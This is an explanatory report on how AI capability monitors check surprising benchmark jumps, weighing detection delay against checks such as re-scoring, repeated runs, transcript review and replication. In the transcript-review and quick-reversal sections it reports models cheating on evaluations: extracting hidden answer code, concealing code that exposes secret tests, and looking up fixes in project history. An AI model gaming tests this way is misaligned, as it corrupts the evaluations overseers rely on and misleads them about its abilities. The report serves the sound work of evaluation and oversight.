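# Speed and confidence in confirming an AI capability jump

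## What a capability jump is and why checking it delays the warning

AI companies release new models every few weeks, and testers compare each model's scores with those of its predecessors. The scores usually rise roughly along a trend. A capability jump is a rise in measured AI ability well above what the earlier trend predicted. A monitor is any person or organization that watches AI capabilities in order to warn others, such as a developer's safety team, an outside evaluation group, a government institute or a forecasting group. A monitor who sees a surprising score can warn at once and risk being wrong, or check first and warn later, but AI systems keep improving during the check.

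On 20 February 2026, METR, a non-profit institute that tests AI models, added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its public chart of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its horizon at about 12 hours. The earlier trend implied six to eight hours, depending on whether the trend line starts in 2019 or 2023. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, but by early March she thought that was much too low.

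A monitor who had to decide that day how to act on the number had little evidence to use. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with almost no progress, an ordinary step along the trend, or a thirteenfold leap. METR's test had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would need. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a public mood that had turned from feverish to panicked. On 3 March, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its measurements.

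### What counts as a jump

The definition depends on a measure and a trend, and either can mislead. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to measure many years of progress on one scale. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the method, gives examples of the tasks. Picking out which of several files probably holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes, and repairing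 a neural network with scrambled internal word representations takes an engineer about eight hours.

Even a careful scale like this one does not settle how big a leap is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so whether a model was a "big leap" depends on what one chose to measure. Fithian (2026) gives statistical support for this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

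The trend line can also shift when no model has changed. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A score far above the old trend line is less far above the new one, so a monitor has to specify the measure and the trend line before calling anything a jump.

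A validation check is a test or analysis that a monitor runs to find out whether an apparent jump is real. If the measurement produced the jump and greater ability did not, the jump is an artefact. Several innocent explanations come up again and again:

- Test items may have leaked into the training data, so that the model has already seen the answers.
- The scoring may contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or a faulty program for marking the work.
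- The model may have exploited the grader and collected the marks without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.
- The new model may have had a larger computing budget than its predecessors, with more room to reason or more attempts at each task.
- Testers may have got too little out of the earlier models, which leaves the trend line too low and makes an ordinary successor look remarkable.

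These problems are common. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to leaked items and wrong answers in coding tests, and notes that OpenAI retired one prominent test, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026, eighteen months after releasing it. In its January revision, METR dropped 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The way testers run a model also affects the result: the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 9.2 minutes with one piece of testing software and 6.0 with another. Developers often publish too little for an outsider to rule out such differences. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in one week in September 2026, and the published coding scores put Meta's ahead. But Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, warned that the comparison meant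 little without details of the tools, prompts and sampling behind each number.

A monitor can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is a warning about a jump that turns out not to be real, and a missed warning, which is when nobody hears about a real jump in time to act. Checks reduce false alarms, but they lengthen the detection delay, the time between a capability appearing and the warning about it. If the delay is long enough, a correct finding becomes a missed warning.

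### From the first result to the public warning

The detection delay begins before anyone runs a test. METR has limited capacity and tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. After its update of 8 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no published time horizon. A model kept in-house goes untested until its developer tests it or gives someone else access. Once testing starts, a warning passes through five stages: a first result, checks, an internal decision, notice to those who can act, and a public warning.

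Getting the first result takes longer than the computing itself. METR's staff first set up access to the model, which for an unreleased one means arranging access controls and fixing unfamiliar software connections. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that will give it tools and manage its work, and remove failures unrelated to its ability. They then launch the main test, with six runs of each task and about 1,000 runs in all. These should finish in a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart runs.

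Checking the results then delays publication. METR searches the runs for reward hacking, both automatically and by hand, and several people review what it finds and correct the scores. They also check whether the model had enough computing budget to finish its work. METR estimates that the whole process, from setting up access to the final analysis, takes at least one to two weeks. A horizon on its chart has therefore already had some validation, which a raw score in a developer's launch post may lack. Further checks can add anything from hours to months.

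Once the results are in, someone has to decide whether they justify a warning. Disagreement about what the evidence means delays that decision, as does waiting for the people with the authority to make it. More data does not always settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had unusually deep access, but much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers on both sides remained unsure how to interpret it.

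Notifying those who can act usually means sending a private message to a government body or to the developer, which can hold back a release or add safeguards. A monitor loses time at this stage if it has to work out whom to call and what it can share under its confidentiality agreements. This is probably the easiest stage to shorten, because a monitor can settle both questions before it has a result to report.

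A public warning can be delayed even when everyone agrees on the finding. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and the institute can stand behind the estimate, so a solid finding about an unreleased model waits for the release. Confidentiality can also weaken a warning. In the Anthropic assessment, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A warning is harder for outsiders to act on when much of its supporting evidence is missing.

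### What a delay means when the frontier is moving

The model under test does not get better while a monitor checks it. The frontier does, meaning the best that any model can do, because developers go on training and releasing others. If the time horizon of the frontier doubles at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is

growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

with both times in the same unit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update of November 2026, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. A six-week delay is 42 days, and 2^(42 ÷ 110) is 1.30, so the frontier grows by 30% before the warning goes out. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from the same update that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a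 working week, which makes 40 hours a convenient starting point. The last column of the table applies the slower doubling time of 196 days that METR had measured for 2019 to 2025.

| Delay | Growth, doubling every 110 days | A 40-hour horizon becomes | Growth, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2% | 41 hours | 1% |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 52 hours | 16% |
| 11 weeks | 62% | 65 hours | 31% |

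The frontier grows very little during a three-day check at either rate, but a six-week check now allows about as much growth as an eleven-week check did on the older trend. A monitor that has not changed its procedures since setting them in 2025 is accepting roughly twice the growth it originally agreed to.

The formula assumes that the trend continues, but it needs only the doubling time, not the exact horizon of any model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the six-week figure between 27% and 34%, a range that hardly matters for a decision. METR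 may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and this possible bias, which remains untested, could change the doubling time.

It is less clear that growth on test tasks carries over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and found that the real-world horizon, at 80% reliability, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that holds generally, usable ability grows less during a six-week delay than the table suggests. But after a real jump, which is the case the monitor cares about, the frontier has just left its trend. If it is now moving faster, the formula gives too low a figure.

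### How much a check can tell a monitor

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how far it can change the monitor's mind, which two quantities describe. The prior probability is how likely the monitor thinks it is, before running the check, that the jump is real. The monitor estimates it, usually roughly, from the record of earlier surprises and the quality of the measurement. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the check's result if the jump is real, divided by the probability of that result if it is not. The monitor learns nothing from a result with a ratio of 1, and learns more the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction.

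Suppose the prior probability that a signal is a real jump is 30%, and the monitor has a check that every real jump passes and half of the false ones pass too. Rerunning the same test might work like this, because a lucky score would tend to vanish but a model trained on the answers would do just as well the second time. Out of 100 such signals, 30 are real and all of them pass. The other 70 are artefacts, and 35 of them pass. So 30 of the 65 signals that pass are real, or 46%. In odds, the likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 50% = 2, which turns 30:70 into 60:70.

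So after a pass, the jump is still slightly more likely to be false than real. A failure, which happens in 35 of the 100 cases, would be far more informative, because no real jump fails this check and the monitor could drop the matter at once. A pass raises the monitor's confidence that the jump is real from 30% to 46% however long the check takes, but the frontier grows by 2% during a three-day check and by 30% during a six-week one.

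## Checks that take hours or days

A monitor can run six checks in the first few days after a surprising score, while the frontier grows by only about 2%. It can re-score the stored answers, repeat the runs, read transcripts of the successes, give the old and new models the same computing budget, look for the same jump on other benchmarks, and try some held-out tasks (tasks that a tester has kept private so that no model can have trained on them). Each check catches only some artefacts.

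### Re-scoring the stored answers

Testers normally keep what a model wrote during a test, so an analyst can re-score those answers with a corrected answer key, a repaired marking program or a different statistical curve, without running the model again. One person can do this in a few hours, and the computing costs almost nothing. Getting the data is harder, because the analyst needs the answers, or at least a pass or fail for every run, and a launch post seldom includes either. But METR publishes its results run by run, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) could use 24,008 runs on 228 tasks from METR's current public release.

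Wrong answer keys are the simplest thing to look for. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a long-used multiple-choice exam. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the 69 disputed questions had wrong keys and that the models' shared answer was correct for 61 of the 69. Correcting all 63 keys could move a model's score by at most 1.2 percentage points, which matters when scores are close to 100% but cannot explain a 20-point jump.

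A different curve can change the result much more. On 20 March 2026, METR (2026) published the results of refitting its stored data in several ways. The correction of 3 March had already lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the startling result in February, then had a horizon of just under 12 hours, and other defensible ways of analysing the same runs lowered it further.

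| Treatment of the same stored runs | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjustment for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour horizon is shorter, even though the model has more successes, because of how METR fits its curve. On that curve, a strong model should pass nearly every very short task. When the model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the horizon.

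The earlier trend had implied a horizon of six to eight hours, so the last three rows put Opus 4.6 on or below the trend line. The line would hardly have moved, since most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10% when METR left out the public tasks, and the adjustment for human times made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

This does not prove that the jump was an artefact. Almost all of the gap between public and private tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The adjustment for human times is also very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%. But a monitor could have learned in an afternoon that the jump depended heavily on a handful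 of tasks.

Rescaling can also change what a given increase means. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In their October 2026 re-analysis, Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Their refitted curves are nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 to 300 minutes. A rise from 4 to 15 minutes looks like just over a year of progress at the older doubling time of 196 days, but on these curves it is a far smaller step than other rises of the same ratio.

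The new curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the old one on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. But it mainly changes the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so using the new one would not have shrunk the February 2026 jump. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the scale could have another flat stretch beyond that point.

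Re-scoring can rule out a bad answer key, a fault in the marking or an unlucky choice of curve. It cannot show whether the model had seen the tasks before, and a model that fooled the marking program will usually fool it again unless someone has fixed it.

### Repeating the runs

A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a high score may be partly luck. Anyone who can pay for the model can check by repeating a public test. The research group Epoch AI ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test that OpenAI has since dropped, in 62 minutes on one 32-core machine. A team that already has the testing software working should allow a day, because some runs will crash.

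Most of the cost is the developer's charge for using the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through those 500 tasks cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on prices collected in June 2026. On SWE-bench Multimodal, a similar test that also involves images, Claude 5 cost $2,270. The differences between models can be much wider. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a median cost of $163 for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, with models ranging from 8 cents to $32 per task.

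A monitor needs more runs to detect a smaller difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured how much the results of coding agents (models that use software tools to work through a task) varied from run to run on one task. Detecting a particular model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, while telling rival agents apart took 39 to 113. A jump worth warning about should be large, so confirming it should take fewer runs than ranking closely matched agents.

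Repeating the same tasks also provides less information than the number of runs suggests. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Ten more tries at a task that the model has already solved three times will probably produce ten more successes, but these would provide little evidence about whether it can solve other tasks of that length. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates.

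Getting a similar score on a second run rules out little more than luck in the model's answers. Leaked answers, reward hacking or a larger budget would each produce that score again.

### Stopping the runs early

A monitor can check the evidence after every run and stop as soon as there is enough, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for this, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

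Suppose the trend predicts that a new model will solve 30% of a certain kind of task, and its launch score suggests 50%. The monitor accepts a 5% chance of confirming a jump that is not there and a 5% chance of dismissing one that is. With a fixed sample it needs about 62 tasks. With Wald's test, the monitor starts from a likelihood ratio of 1 and updates it after each task:

- a success multiplies the ratio by 0.50 ÷ 0.30 = 1.67;
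- a failure multiplies it by 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71.

The monitor stops and accepts the 50% rate when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and accepts the 30% rate when it falls to 1/19. Six successes in a row would be enough to accept the 50% rate, and nine failures in a row to accept the 30% rate.

Logarithms turn the test's multiplications into additions, so they can be used to estimate its average length. If the model's true success rate is 50%, each success adds 0.511 to the logarithm of the ratio and each failure subtracts 0.336, for an average gain of 0.087 per task. The test ends at +2.94 (the logarithm of 19) in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in 5%, so the average end point is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.087 gives about 30 tasks. If the true rate is 30%, the same calculation gives about 32. The actual averages are slightly higher, because the last task usually moves the ratio a little past the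 boundary.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's method to AI agents and notes that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer tasks on average. In its example, which tests whether an agent still passes 90% of its runs or has slipped to 80%, a fixed sample takes 109 runs, while Wald's test takes about 52 on average if the rate is still 90%. But an individual test can run long. In the 30%-against-50% example, a model whose true rate is 40% would need about 50 tasks on average and could easily go past 62, so the monitor should set a maximum beforehand.

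The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that once the success rate is known, the result of one task doesn't help predict the next. Thirty runs consisting of six attempts at each of five tasks break this assumption badly. If the attempts at each task always agree, the monitor has only five independent observations. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar problems, so a sample drawn from one or two families has the same weakness. It is safer to use 30 different tasks from many families, in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a stopping rule can also fail if the tester picks tasks based on earlier results or if the model changes during the test. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) points out that two testers may stop at different points and report different scores, because the stopping point depends on the results so far.

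Stopping early may not save any time, because a monitor that can run all 62 tasks at once gets the full sample as soon as the slowest one finishes. It often saves little money too. Running 32 fewer tasks saves $46 to $60 at the SWE-bench Verified prices above, but about $1,000 at $32 a task. Wald's test is most useful when tasks are expensive, people have to mark the answers, or the monitor has few private tasks and does not want to expose them all.

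Stopping individual runs early also cuts the cost. Shi and colleagues do this once a small program, trained on the behaviour of earlier agents, predicts the outcome with high confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed an agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. It is riskier during a suspected jump, because a much more capable model may recover from positions in which its predecessors always failed.

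Ndzomga instead keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70% and still ranks agents well. But the subset predicts scores on the full test much less reliably, especially for agents with unfamiliar software around the model, and confirming a jump depends on the size of the score. The share of tasks needed also varies a lot between tests. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to see how many tasks it took to tell which of two agents was ahead. It took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, a test of using apps, and 90% in SWE-bench Verified.

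If luck were the only other explanation, a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise a prior probability of 30% to 89%. But a model that has seen the answers also scores 50% and reaches the boundary just as quickly.

### Reading transcripts of the successes

A transcript records the commands the model gave during a run, the files it opened, the results it got and sometimes its written reasoning. A reviewer reads the successful runs to check whether the model solved the task or found a way around it. The most useful runs to read are those on tasks that the old model failed and the new one passes, since those tasks account for the jump.

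METR (2026) reported in June that its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and elsewhere it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. The time horizon was 11.3 hours with the cheating runs counted as failures, over 270 hours with them counted as successes, and 71 hours with them left out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust. Only five of its tasks are designed to take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder notes, so a few cheating runs on long tasks can change the estimate enormously.

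Cheating is common enough to check for every time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. The news site The Decoder reports that models cheated in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. If every attempt had succeeded and gone unnoticed, cheating could have added up to 14 points to a score, or 14 of the 20 points in a jump from 30% to 50%.

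Transcript review mainly requires skilled people's time. At 15 minutes a transcript, one reviewer needs ten hours for 40 successful runs, and the transcript of a long run can take much longer. A full METR test produces about 1,000 runs, so a program has to pick out the suspicious ones first. The US standards agency NIST combined such a program with human review and still warned that it could have missed cases. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says only that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated undetected.

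Outsiders can do this check only if the tester publishes the transcripts. Even an evaluator that runs the model itself may not see its full reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not every monitor can expect that access.

Reading the transcripts can rule out obvious reward hacking and catch runs that the marking program wrongly passed. It is much less effective at detecting leaked answers, because a model that remembers a solution can present it as if it had just worked it out. A more capable model may also hide its cheating better, so this check could become less reliable as capability jumps get larger.

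### Giving old and new models the same budget

A tester can rule out a larger computing budget as the explanation by running both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same limit on attempts, words of output or dollars. This also corrects for poor earlier testing of the old model, which now gets the current software too.

Running two models once each on SWE-bench Verified costs about $1,400 to $1,900 at June 2026 prices and takes one to three days. Both models must be available, but developers withdraw old ones. If the new model is unreleased, its developer must give the tester access and let them set the budget.

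Published costs can sometimes show whether higher spending explains a gain. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI agents that control robots, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 91% of one set of tasks at an estimated $60 a task, while Opus 5.5 solved 99.2% at $18. Higher spending cannot explain that improvement, because the cost per task fell. But the paper warns that a reported budget may include only the run that produced the result and leave out abandoned attempts, so a monitor needs the full record of spending before relying on such a comparison.

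Testing both models at a single equal budget may still mislead, because an old model may stop improving after an hour while a new one keeps making progress for ten. The measured size of the jump then depends on where the tester sets the limit. Testing at two or three budget levels reveals this dependence but costs two or three times as much. None of these runs rule out leaked answers, which help the new model at any budget.

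### Looking for the same jump elsewhere

A model that has become much more capable in general should do unusually well on several tests. Anyone can compare published scores in an hour or two. If there are no published scores, someone has to run the tests. Running one agent on the eight benchmarks in Ndzomga's comparison cost a median of roughly $800, though the most expensive model cost $2,829 to run on a single benchmark.

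METR relied on this check when its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. This required no new runs, but it depended on scores from the developer.

If several benchmarks show the same rise, a fault in any one of them is unlikely to explain it. Agreement is weaker evidence if the benchmarks draw on the same public material, because one leak can then raise several scores. A larger budget can also raise all of them. The monitor should choose the benchmarks before looking at the results, because at least one of ten tests will often show a rise by chance.

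Disagreement between checks is hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 did especially well on optimisation tasks, so its gain may have been real but narrow. A narrow jump may be exactly what matters to a monitor worried about one dangerous skill.

### Running a small set of held-out tasks

Testing a model on held-out tasks is the most direct quick check for leaked answers. If the model has learned the public tasks, its advantage should shrink on private ones of the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cited growing contamination, meaning test material in the training data, as a reason for dropping the benchmark.

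*Identical Runs, Different Results* reports a related effect. Coding agents improved a program by tuning it on one year's data, but the gains shrank by two-thirds on a later year's data. The later data showed that the agents had fitted their work to the first year, which they could have done without seeing any answers in advance.

Running 30 tasks takes a few hours and costs about $43 to $56, at the $1.43 to $1.87 per task seen on SWE-bench Verified. Writing the tasks, testing the marking and paying skilled people to attempt them takes more time and money. This took several researcher-years for METR's longer tasks, so a monitor that starts writing them after the signal arrives will be too late for a quick check. In practice, only evaluators, government institutes and companies that already have a stock of private tasks can run one. Running the tasks through a developer's service also reveals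 their text to the developer, so they may not stay private if the developer keeps its records.

The monitor needs the old model's score on the same private tasks. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a low score means that the public test leaked or just that the private tasks are harder. Small samples also give imprecise results. With 30 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval extends about 18 points in each direction, which is narrow enough to detect a drop from 80% to 20% but not one from 50% to 40%. Private tasks do not protect against reward hacking or a larger budget.

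### Claims that fell within days

In the third week of February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Sakana said that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary ones. Because it had published them, outside users could examine and rerun the code, and their findings overturned the claim. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and an OpenAI researcher found a bug in the code. By 24 February the newsletter Import AI (2025) had reported that the system cheated its evaluation. Sakana apologised, and its CEO's revised estimate was a gain of 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

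IQuest-Coder-V1, a Chinese coding model that anyone can download, had a similar reversal in the first days of January 2026. Its makers announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had also published the model's transcripts, and readers noticed that it sometimes searched the project's stored history and found the fix it was supposed to write. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* traces the fault to outdated test software and reports that a rerun in the official environment gave 76.2%, one point below Claude Sonnet 4.5. The set-up in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* prevents models from looking up the fix by deleting the later history and blocking network access.

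A quick check can also overturn only a small part of a claim. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The remaining 719 stayed up, so a monitor would have been wrong to treat the first withdrawal as proof that the results in general were an artefact.

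Outsiders could check Sakana's and IQuest's claims within days because the companies had published their models' work along with the scores. When a developer publishes only a percentage, outsiders have to run new tests or look at other benchmarks, and they can check very little if the model is not yet public.

The times below are estimates for a team that already has access and working test software. The costs are the 2025 and 2026 prices given above and exclude staff pay.

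| Check | Who can do it, and with what access | Time and money | Can exclude | Cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score stored answers | Anyone with the answers or a pass or fail for each run | A few hours; almost nothing | Wrong answer keys, marking faults, dependence on one curve | Leaked answers, larger budget |
| Repeat the runs | Anyone with the model and the test | About a day; $715–935 for one pass of SWE-bench Verified | A lucky score | Leaked answers, reward hacking, larger budget |
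| Read transcripts of successes | The tester, or outsiders if it publishes them | Ten hours for 40 short transcripts, days for long ones; mostly staff time | Visible reward hacking, wrongly passed runs | Memorised answers, well-hidden cheating |
| Equalise the budget | Anyone with both models and control of the settings | One to three days; about $1,400–1,900 for two passes | Larger budget, poorly tested predecessor | Leaked answers |
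| Compare other benchmarks | Anyone, if scores exist; otherwise anyone with the model | An hour or two with published scores; otherwise days and roughly $800 for eight benchmarks | A fault in a single benchmark | A leak or larger budget that affects several; a real but narrow jump may also fail |
| Run 30 held-out tasks | Holders of private tasks with access to both models | A few hours; about $43–56 per model, plus the earlier cost of writing the tasks | A large effect from leaked answers | Small differences, reward hacking, larger budget |

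## Checks that take weeks or months

After the quick checks, a monitor may still not know whether outsiders would get the same score with their own set-up, or whether the human completion times behind the scale are right. The monitor may also not know whether the test is hard enough to measure the new model, or whether a gain on test tasks helps anyone do real work. Answering these questions takes from a week to most of a year. The frontier grows more than threefold in six months at the 110-day doubling time.

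The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) how long its members' own tests for dangerous abilities take, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether the model removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks once the testers have the model. If the result is worrying, the testers may then simulate a large part of an attack, often with human participants. The Forum gives no fixed duration for these simulations. Developers already have the model and a testing team, but outsiders usually have to arrange access first.

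### Replication by an outside group

An outside group replicates a result by measuring the same ability with its own software and settings, preferably on tasks the developer has never seen. Rerunning the developer's test keeps the developer's choices, so it mainly shows whether the score was lucky. A replication also shows whether the result depends on those choices, including which tools the model had, how much computing it could use and what counted as a pass.

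Getting access to a public model takes minutes. For an unreleased one, the developer has to agree, open an account and state which version it is providing. To test a model that anyone can download, METR must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no records of the private tasks. METR needs at least one to two weeks from setting up access to the final analysis, and the frontier grows by 5–9% in that time.

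The model charges for a full METR test are modest. Its roughly 1,000 runs would cost $1,400 to $1,900 at the June 2026 prices for SWE-bench Verified, or $32,000 at $32 a task, the price of the most expensive agent in Ndzomga's comparison. METR's longest tasks probably cost more than these per-task prices, and several people have to work on the test for the whole period.

One well-known replication took four months, almost all of it spent waiting for access to the model. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, so a second measurement was worth having, but outsiders could not use o3 until OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025. Two days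 later, Epoch AI reported that the released version scored about 10%.

Epoch AI offered several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used more powerful software around the model or let it compute for longer on each problem. The two tests also used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. The models differed too, since OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had included a second, lower score for o3, close to the one Epoch AI later found.

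Both scores could therefore be correct, for different models with different budgets. The replication also confirmed much of the jump, because 10% was still five times the previous best. A monitor who warned in December of a large advance in mathematics would have been right about the advance but would have overstated what the public was about to get.

The replication came 119 days after the announcement, and testing took at most two of those days. At today's doubling time, the frontier would more than double in that time. A monitor that wants faster replications should therefore work on access agreements before trying to speed up its tests. Outsiders who work inside a company can sometimes avoid the wait, but the company sets the terms.

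### New human baselines

A human baseline is a measurement of how well skilled people perform the same tasks as the model, or how long they take. Time horizons are expressed in human working time, so they depend entirely on these baselines. If a task listed as taking 16 hours actually takes people eight, solving it is much less impressive.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For some tasks, including many of the longest, METR has no reliable times, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task for faults.

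METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work as their regular job. But it averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if many people gave up. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

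If the human times are wrong by the same factor on every task, all the models' horizons move by that factor and no jump appears. An error confined to the longest tasks can produce a jump, because only the newest models solve enough of those tasks for it to matter. This was the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by more than a third when METR adjusted for errors in the human times. To check the adjustment, METR would have needed more people to attempt the long tasks.

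Paying contractors to attempt tasks is expensive. Suppose a monitor has 20 contractors, who each work 30 hours a week and cost $100 an hour. The monitor wants three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks. Assume that half of all attempts fail and that every attempt takes the full task length.

| Length of each task | Working hours for 180 attempts | Pay | Calendar time | Frontier growth meanwhile |
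|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 2,880 | $288,000 | 5 weeks | 25% |
| 40 hours | 7,200 | $720,000 | 12 weeks | 70% |

If the horizon doubles every 110 days, a frontier that starts at 40 hours will reach 68 hours by the time the monitor finishes timing 40-hour tasks. The cost and duration of timing rise in proportion to task length. To keep up, the monitor must pay twice as much for each new set of baselines, or settle for fewer tasks, fewer attempts or more guesses.

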